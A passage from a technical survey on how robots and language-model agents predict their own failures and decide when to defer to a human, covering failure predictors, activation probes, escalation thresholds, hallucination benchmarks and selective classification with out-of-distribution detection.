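*SAFE* tests whether a predictor trained on some tasks works on others. The table gives the predictor's average AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones, alongside those of three scores adapted from novelty detection. Like Heng and Soh's, these scores compare an input's similarity to past successes with its similarity to past failures. The density model, logpZO, learns the distribution of each group.

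| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, small network | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Density model | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

In simulation, the predictor did almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones, but on the real robot it lost most of its advantage over chance when the tasks were unseen. *SAFE* suggests that this is because the 13 real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common. In most failures in one simulated setting, the robot's movements became unstable and its arm ended up in strange positions. A predictor can recognise that pattern in a new task, but it has no shared pattern to use when each task has its own kind of failure.

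Vision-language-action models typically succeed on 30% to 60% of attempts at unseen tasks, so *SAFE* argues that unfamiliarity should not count as failure. A perfect novelty detector would flag every run of an unseen task, so its AUROC for separating failures from successes among those runs would be 0.5. Even a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.64 can therefore be more useful.

Thresholds transfer to new tasks less reliably than rankings. When *SAFE* set its threshold on seen tasks and applied it to unseen ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. Podolinsky and colleagues built a predictor that reads features from the layers of a robot's model. On unseen tasks, it kept both missed failures and false alarms within their limits in up to 86% of runs of the experiment, compared with at most 21% for other methods.

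### Finding more failures, or doing without them

One way around the shortage is to learn from smaller mistakes. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) points out that small errors are more frequent than catastrophic failures and can add up to a catastrophe. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) uses two models. One predicts errors in the robot's perception from its camera image, and the other estimates how likely those errors are to make navigation fail. The first model has plenty of data to learn from, but the method can miss failures that perception errors do not cause.

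Another remedy is to record the agent's errors on data it was not trained on. Hecker and colleagues divided their driving data into three equal parts, one for the driving network, one for the failure predictor and one for testing. Errors on the driving network's own training data would have made it look too reliable, but the split left it only a third of the data. With cross-validation, which wastes less data, an engineer can divide the data into five parts, train five copies of the agent, each on four of the parts, and record each copy's errors on the part it has not seen. This yields a realistic outcome for every example, although the copies, trained on four fifths of the data, may make different errors from the final agent.

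Engineers can also produce failures deliberately. Corbière and colleagues suggested generating artificial errors, for instance with adversarial images, but did not test this. Predictors trained this way might learn to recognise the alterations instead of the causes of ordinary errors. Xie and colleagues collected real failures. When the classifier classed the agent as stuck in the maze, the agent moved at random for the rest of the run, which added more varied examples of irreversible states. Without this step, the agent learned more slowly.

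In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train only on successful runs. Their best method, the original version of logpZO, uses a network that converts observations from successful runs into noise with a bell-curve distribution. If it converts a new observation into improbable noise, the robot may be failing. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Guessing would give 50%. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) also avoid failure data. They measure the Mahalanobis distance of a robot model's last-layer features from its training data and add a second detector that catches different failures.

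A failure predictor trained only on successes is effectively a novelty detector, so it can raise false alarms when an agent copes well with something new. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels had to use a green one, and it sometimes succeeded. But when they set thresholds under familiar conditions and then changed the towel or the starting position, most methods raised many false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that these successes were often slow or jerky and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Setting the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first.

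## Agents that estimate their own competence

An agent can estimate its own competence instead of relying on a separate failure predictor. A robot can keep a table of how much independence it can handle in each situation and revise the table whenever a person approves or overrides one of its actions. A language model can write an estimate of its chance of success in words. If that estimate is unreliable, researchers can try to read a better one from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt.

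### Learning from approvals and overrides

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that decides both what to do and how much help to request. For every action, it picks one of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a human performs the action. At the second, the robot proposes the action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts while a human watches and can override it. At the highest, it acts unsupervised.

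An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy that the robot may use for each action in each situation. A feedback profile holds the robot's estimates of how the human will respond, such as how likely they are to approve crossing a busy road. The robot updates these estimates after each approval, refusal or override. It then plans how to reach its goal with the least total effort, including the human's.

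Suppose, for example, that asking for approval carries a penalty of 1, a human takeover carries a penalty of 5, and the human takes over after every refusal. If the robot estimates a 90% chance of approval, asking has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, so it asks. If it estimates a 10% chance, asking has an expected penalty of 5.5, so it hands over immediately. The two options have the same expected penalty when the chance of approval is 20%.

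The robot sometimes tries a neighbouring level to learn how people respond there, but it needs a human's permission to use a level that its profile does not yet allow. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They prove that the robot eventually settles on the optimal level for every action if the human's responses follow a fixed pattern, the robot keeps meeting every situation, and the human would permit each level along the way.

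In one simulation, a delivery robot crossed a campus with crosswalks and coloured doors. The colours indicated which doors it was allowed to open, but their meaning varied by building, so the robot could learn it only from feedback. On its first run along a fixed route, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. After 150 runs, it no longer asked for approval, but left 12.5% of its actions to the human and performed the rest unsupervised. Learning this took about 275 pieces of feedback, all from help the robot requested while working.

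Basich and colleagues define a robot's competence as the optimal level of autonomy given how the human actually responds, so it depends on both the robot and the human. They point out that a human who misjudges the robot can keep its competence low. The robot would then keep asking for help with doors it could open alone. By the same logic, a human who overrates the robot could teach it to act alone on tasks where it fails.

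The robot's perception is another limit. If it can open push doors but not pull doors, and cannot tell them apart, a human's consistent approvals will look random to it. It then settles on whichever level of autonomy works best on average across both kinds, which may be a low one.

A table of this kind contains no feedback about a new situation, so the robot's behaviour there depends on its initial autonomy profile and on what it can generalise from similar situations. Basich and colleagues recommend a strict initial profile where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and a looser one where the consequences would be minor. In effect, the robot defers to a human in new situations only when failure would be serious.

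### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model faces too many different situations for a table of its competence in each, but it can attach a probability to each answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested two ways of obtaining this probability, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Kadavath and colleagues measure a model's confidence in two ways. For the first, P(True), they let the model answer a question, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "true". The second, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer, and it does not depend on any particular answer. They add an extra output to the model and train it to predict how often the model's answers to a question will be right,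 which gives the agent a built-in failure predictor. If the model gets a question right in 12 of 20 attempts, for example, the correct P(IK) is 60%.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities. P(True) also separated right answers from wrong ones on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming, and it worked better when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the same question. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration. That option is the correct choice when the right answer is missing from the list, as it is for an input from a new class.

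P(IK) transferred only partly to new tasks. After training on trivia alone, it could still help distinguish the arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems the model would solve from those it would not. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks, so an engineer could not safely compare them with a fixed cost threshold. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, which is useful for an agent that can look things up before deciding whether to ask a human.

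A model trained to predict its own success might learn only which questions are hard for everybody. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge.

Later work found no advantage in having a model judge its own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own correctness and each other's on a broad set of exam questions. When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. The strength of the judging model mattered more than whether it had written the answer. An engineer may therefore get a better competence estimate for a weak agent by asking a stronger model than by asking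 the agent itself.

### Reading an estimate from activations

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that takes another model's activations as its input. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a typical probe for correctness computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit w and b to questions that the model has already answered rightly or wrongly. The model itself does not change, and the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it.

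In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, after it had read the question but before it began to answer. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, better than the models' stated confidence did. An agent with such a probe could defer to a human before using any computation to generate an answer.

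*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model that forecasts events. The model's stated probabilities were overconfident, but probes recovered a well-calibrated estimate from its activations. That estimate was already present at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, so a program could use it to decide whether to accept a forecast immediately, let the model reason, or retrieve more information. The paper attributes the overconfidence more to poor reporting than to poor self-knowledge. It suggests training models to state the probed estimate, but leaves open whether this would damage the signal the probes read.

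*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's decisions to abstain on multiple-choice questions followed its internal confidence, but that this confidence was a weak guide to whether it was right. Probes that read the model's activations just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variation in a calibrated confidence score and 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. But they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the calibrated score's 0.62. The activations held no further information about correctness that helped to predict when the model would abstain.

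The findings on the forecaster and on Gemma are compatible, because an estimate can be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If an agent is right 60% of the time and reports 60% for every question, it is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that corrects overconfidence may therefore still leave the agent unable to tell which questions to hand over.

### When a familiar name passes for knowledge

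Some of a language model's confidence comes from recognising names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations with a few features from a very large set. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

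Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The main feature for unknown names responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a film called "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They therefore behave like a novelty detector that formed during training.

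Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect what the model does by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse nearly every question in a set about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the unmodified model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so its internal features distinguished known from unknown names better than its own statements did.

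Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that lead the model to say it cannot answer seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names and topics suppress this group. They do so when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default group stays active and the model says it can find no record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the familiar-name features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

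The same mechanism can produce an invented answer without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. Several known-name features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors.

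In the Karpathy case, the features responded to a familiar name, but the question required a particular fact about the person. The model handled a familiar input badly, as with the mislabelled frog from the CIFAR-10 test set. A trigger that hands over only questions about unknown names will catch the one about Batkin and miss the one about Karpathy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues more broadly that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not whether an answer is true. If so, a probe may also accept a false answer that draws on real knowledge about its subject.

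These explanations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their normal values to change the model's answers, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. They also say their tracing method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence of a signal that goes beyond name recognition. Using only questions that a Gemma chat model answered rather than refused, they searched for features whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it also responds to missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A trigger based on this feature would catch some of the invented answers that the model gives instead of refusing, but it would still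 make many mistakes.

### Eight models and a choice to escalate

An agent also needs a threshold to turn its estimate into a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the cost rule for language-model agents, measured thresholds and self-estimates separately in eight models from four families. In the main tests, the models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. After each prediction, the model chose to implement it or escalate to a human.

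To measure the threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied an accuracy figure with each case. For example, the prompt for a loan might give a 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700. They fitted a line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracies. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line reaches a 50% escalation rate. The right-hand column below, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse, shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

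| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy, so no cost ratio would justify it. The test prompts specified no costs, so the other thresholds are not wrong in themselves. But an operator who replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent without asking for one. Neither size nor architecture predicted which models would be cautious.

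DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30% of cases without the figure, and it also escalated 30% when the prompt implied an accuracy of 85%, they take 85% as its self-estimate. This assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty in the same way as to a figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

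By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 too high in one involving Wikipedia comments.

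Overconfidence did not predict how readily a model would act. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but also one of the two highest thresholds.

Prompting improved the decisions of both models on which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried it. When an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate if its estimated chance of being right is below 75%. Without instructions about cost, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases. Stating the costs raised this only to 63.9%, and letting the model reason at length without stating them gave 61.9%. Doing both raised it to 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's figure from 64.7% to 87.1%.

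Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used worked examples to train Qwen3.5-9B to copy the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. For example, with an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the agent should act. The tuned model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases on every data set, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

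Without the accuracy figure in the hotel and loan prompts, the tuned model's score fell to about 84%. It still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It had learned the decision rule but not how reliable its own predictions were.

Even the 84% overstates the model's skill, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, which is above the accuracy figures the model usually invents, so it escalates, and that is nearly always right. At a ratio of 2 the threshold is 50%, so the same figures lead it to act, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4 the threshold is 75%, at the bottom of the invented range, so the right decision depends on the true accuracy, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. An engineer can train an agent to apply the cost rule, but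 must still supply a sound estimate of the agent's accuracy, for example from past results on similar cases.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

An agent that works through a long task has more evidence about its chances of success than one that answers a single question. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether language models learn from such evidence. They offered each model a series of nine programming jobs. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a model should accept a job if its chance of success is above 50%. Each model could solve about half of the jobs.

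Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. The models' choices were roughly rational given these estimates, so their losses came mainly from the estimates themselves. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more as they gained experience, mostly by accepting fewer jobs, since they became only slightly better at telling which ones they could do.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of longer tasks, in which the models fixed problems in real software. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose fastest on tasks they would go on to solve, so it became better at distinguishing successes from failures. Later it also rose on tasks they would fail, and it distinguished the two less well than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got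 better at telling success from failure as they worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a separate copy of the agent's model make the estimates on 100 harder software tasks, before, during and after each attempt. In one version of the review after the attempt, they prompted the copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

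| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than those made with the finished code in view, but with only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated 45% before the attempt because the task depended on the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. The finished code looked sensible and the estimate rose to 82%, but the code failed.

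Looking for bugs made the estimates less overconfident. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, so a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave better calibration.

That correction would not have produced a useful trigger. With an AUROC of 0.58, GPT's corrected estimates could differ only slightly between tasks, and most would be close to its overall success rate of 35%. Under the cost rule, the agent should then hand over almost every task if an error is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a deferral.

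Estimates made during the attempt were no better as a trigger for handing the decision to a human. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. A trigger based on falling confidence would therefore have interrupted both. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, well below its true success rate.

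Barkan and colleagues saw the confidence of Claude models rise during a task, while Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall. One possible reason is that the agent in Barkan's test was judging work it was still doing, whereas Kaddour's test used a separate copy of the model to judge the attempt. The two studies also used different models and tasks. In both studies, an agent's confidence partway through a task could change a lot without predicting the outcome well.

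### How often current models guess

Factual questions give a simpler test of whether a model declines to answer when it should. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 such questions in six subject areas. It penalises wrong answers, so a model can score higher by abstaining than by guessing wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without such a penalty encourage models to attempt every question, and encourage companies to train them to do so. At launch, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

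The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The firm's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. An earlier post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

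If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% also answers about 24 of the other 40 incorrectly, so more than a quarter of its answers are false. The one with a rate of 4% gives only one or two wrong answers and leaves the remaining questions to a human.

A low rate does not prove that a model can estimate its own competence, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Abstaining on a question that the model would have got right also lowers the rate, because it adds to the questions not answered correctly without adding a wrong answer. A cautious threshold can therefore lower the rate just as well as a better estimate of competence can, so an operator has to check how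 many questions the model still answers correctly to tell the two apart.

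## One rule that weighs novelty against expected error

An agent can have two reasons to defer on the same input: the input looks unfamiliar, and the agent's answer would be doubtful even if it were familiar. The trigger that Li, Sha and colleagues tested has a separate threshold for each reason, so an input that narrowly passes both is not deferred. A single rule can add the two risks instead. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) uses the name SCOD, for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data, for the problem of deferring both on unfamiliar inputs and on familiar inputs that the agent would get wrong. In the paper's definition, every unfamiliar input belongs to a new class, so acting on one is always a mistake.

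### Deriving the rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, work out the best rule for an agent that knows how common each input is. Suppose that a share π of inputs is unfamiliar. An error on a familiar input costs 1, deferring on a familiar input costs d, and acting on an unfamiliar input costs c. In the simplest version, deferring on an unfamiliar input costs nothing. Let r(x) be the probability that the model gets x wrong if x is familiar, and let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of x among familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Then the expected costs that x contributes are

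acting: (1 − π) × p_in(x) × r(x) + π × p_out(x) × c

deferring: (1 − π) × p_in(x) × d

The agent should defer when acting costs more. Dividing both lines by (1 − π) × p_in(x) gives

r(x) + [πc/(1 − π)] × g(x) > d

where g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) is the density ratio, which is high for inputs that are much more common among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. If π is zero, the novelty term disappears and Chow's rule remains, with d in place of L/E.

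Take π = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 0.2, so that the weight on g is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

| r | g | Novelty term | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.106 | act |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.272 | defer |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.261 | defer |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.217 | defer |

The agent defers on the second input because of novelty, although the input still has an 82% chance of being familiar. It defers on the third because it would probably do badly even if the input is familiar. On the fourth, neither term alone exceeds 0.2, but their sum does.

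The decision also depends on π, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, which an engineer rarely knows in advance. If π is 1% instead of 10%, the weight on g falls to about 0.01 and the agent acts on the second input. With r at 0.05, the agent would then defer only at a density ratio of about 15 or higher, compared with 1.35 before.

Costs can be just as hard to specify. The engineer can instead set a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of unfamiliar ones, and Franc and colleagues show that the best rule is still a weighted sum of r and g. In a test on synthetic data, they set these limits at 70% and 20%. The best weighted sum met both limits, and the agent got 13.3% of the accepted familiar inputs wrong, compared with 15.7% using the density ratio alone. No threshold on expected error alone met both limits.

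Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) derived a rule of the same form at about the same time in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They started from a limit on the share of all inputs that the agent may defer.

### Good novelty detectors that let errors through

Xia and Bouganis tested existing scores on both kinds of input. They trained ResNet-50 networks to sort photographs into 200 ImageNet classes, and the networks mislabelled 19% of the familiar test images. The unfamiliar images came from nine data sets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes to colonoscopy video frames and random noise. They measured how well each score distinguished correctly classified images from misclassified ones and, separately, from unfamiliar ones.

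| Score | AUROC, correct answers against errors | AUROC, correct answers against unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| ViM | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| GradNorm | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| SIRC | 0.90 | 0.93 |

ViM adds the residual to the energy score. The residual is the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions in which familiar features vary. GradNorm combines the softmax output with the overall size of the features. Energy and ViM were slightly better than softmax at detecting unfamiliar images, on average, but much worse at detecting the networks' own errors.

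This loss may not show up in a standard novelty test, because a score can improve on the test in two ways. One is to rank unfamiliar images lower, which also helps a deferral trigger. The other is to rank misclassified familiar images higher, among the correctly classified ones, which makes familiar images easier to tell from unfamiliar ones but lets more errors through. When the unfamiliar images were plants and animals from iNaturalist, the energy score beat softmax on the novelty test mainly by ranking misclassified familiar images higher.

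The results also varied greatly between data sets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct answers, ViM accepted 0.3% of the noise images, while softmax accepted 57%. Of the images from ImageNet classes that resembled the familiar ones, ViM accepted 80% and softmax 60%.

Xia and Bouganis then varied the share of unfamiliar images and the penalty for accepting one. Softmax did best when the networks' own errors made up most of the total penalty, and other scores improved relative to it as unfamiliar images became more common or their penalty rose. This agrees with the two-term rule, in which the weight on novelty grows with both π and c.

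### SIRC and its blind spot

SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), the last row of the table, is Xia and Bouganis's own method. It starts from a softmax-based confidence score and lowers it when a second score shows that the input is very unfamiliar. Using the maximum softmax probability s, with their default settings, the combined score is

−(1 − s) × (1 + exp(−(z + 3)))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the input's familiarity score exceeds the average for familiar data. For an input of average familiarity, the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking hardly changes. Five standard deviations below the average it is 8.4, and an input with 90% confidence then ranks level with an ordinary input that has only 20% confidence.

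The version of SIRC in the table uses the entropy of the softmax output for confidence and the residual for familiarity. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, it accepted 30% of unfamiliar images, compared with 38% for entropy alone. Both accepted 54% of the networks' errors. SIRC was also little affected by a misleading second score. On the colonoscopy frames, where the residual did worse than chance, adding it to the energy score (as ViM does) raised the share of frames accepted from 14% to 45%, while adding it to entropy through SIRC raised the share only from 17.5% to 18.1%.

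But SIRC multiplies its two terms, whereas the optimal rule is a sum. If the classifier gives its answer a probability of one, 1 − s is zero and the input gets the highest possible SIRC score, however unfamiliar it is. Under the optimal rule, a large enough density ratio leads to deferral even when r is zero. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general, and *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) does too.

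### Estimating the density ratio

In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues describe the optimal trigger as a straight line on a plot of r against g, separating the inputs to accept from those to defer. Their version does not require π. The engineer sets the minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake. With equal weights and a share of 90%, the score is r + 0.9 × g, and the engineer can set the threshold using only familiar data.

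The sum needs g itself, or something proportional to it, whereas a novelty detector normally provides only a ranking.

Familiar data alone is not enough to estimate g. Franc and colleagues prove that no learning method that sees only familiar data, however much of it, can guarantee a nearly optimal trigger for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, where familiar values centred on 0 and foreign ones on 2, the familiar data would be the same if the foreign values centred on −2. An engineer can avoid this limit by making an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. If the engineer assumes they are spread evenly over all possible values, for instance, g is inversely proportional to p_in, and the novelty term becomes a penalty for low density, as in distance rejection.

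Another way around it is to record the inputs that a deployed agent receives, a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that nobody has to label. A second classifier learns to tell this mixture from known familiar data, and its output gives the ratio of how common an input is in the mixture to how common it is in the familiar data. If half the mixture is unfamiliar, that ratio equals 0.5 × g + 0.5, so an input three times as common in the mixture has a g of 5. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs in the mixture at the same time.

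The tests used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and mixtures of images that were half unfamiliar. The table gives a score in per cent, where lower is better. The score adds half the error rate on accepted familiar images to half the share of unfamiliar images accepted, then averages this sum over all acceptance rates for familiar images. SSB-hard contains images from ImageNet categories outside the usual thousand, and ReAct is the method that caps unusually large feature values.

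| Trigger | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 17.5 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Softmax plus ReAct, weighted sum | 17.9 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Softmax and GradNorm, SIRC | 17.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Learned density ratio alone | 14.3 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Softmax plus learned density ratio | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The weighted sum was much better than either of its parts, but only with the learned ratio g. With an ordinary novelty score in place of g, the sum sometimes did worse than SIRC.

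Much of the weighted sum's lead over SIRC also comes from having a formula for its weight. In a further test, Franc and colleagues gave both methods a density ratio learned from unmixed unfamiliar images. On SSB-hard, using the best settings for the test data reduced SIRC's cost from 13.2% with its default settings to 6.6%, and the weighted sum's from 6.1% to 5.9%. With the best settings for both, SIRC was very slightly better on one of the five data sets, NINCO.

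### When the unfamiliar inputs change

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on the same unfamiliar data sets from which it had learned its ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues examined the case where the unfamiliar data used for training and testing come from different sources. Their "plug-in" triggers insert estimates of r and g into the optimal rule. One version uses the softmax score and an existing novelty score, and needs only familiar data. Another learns both quantities from familiar data and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data.

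The test used a CIFAR-100 classifier and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. The penalty was 0.25 for an error on a familiar image and 0.75 for accepting an unfamiliar one. The table gives the average penalty per accepted image across all rates of deferral.

| Trigger | House numbers | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.344 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.311 |
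| Plug-in, residual, familiar data only | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.264 |
| Plug-in, mixture from the test's own source | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.218 |
| Plug-in, mixture from Open Images | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.292 |

A mixture that contained photographs from Open Images, a large general collection, gave the lowest cost when the unfamiliar images showed places, but a higher cost than softmax alone when they showed house numbers. A trigger that has learned the wrong kind of novelty can evidently be worse than one that ignores novelty. The last two rows are not strictly comparable, because unfamiliar images made up 90% of the Open Images mixture and only 10% of the other mixture.

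Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that poor estimates increase the plug-in trigger's loss by at most four times the sum of two average errors. One is the error in the class probabilities, and the other is the error in the probability that an input is familiar, computed as if familiar and novel inputs were equally common.

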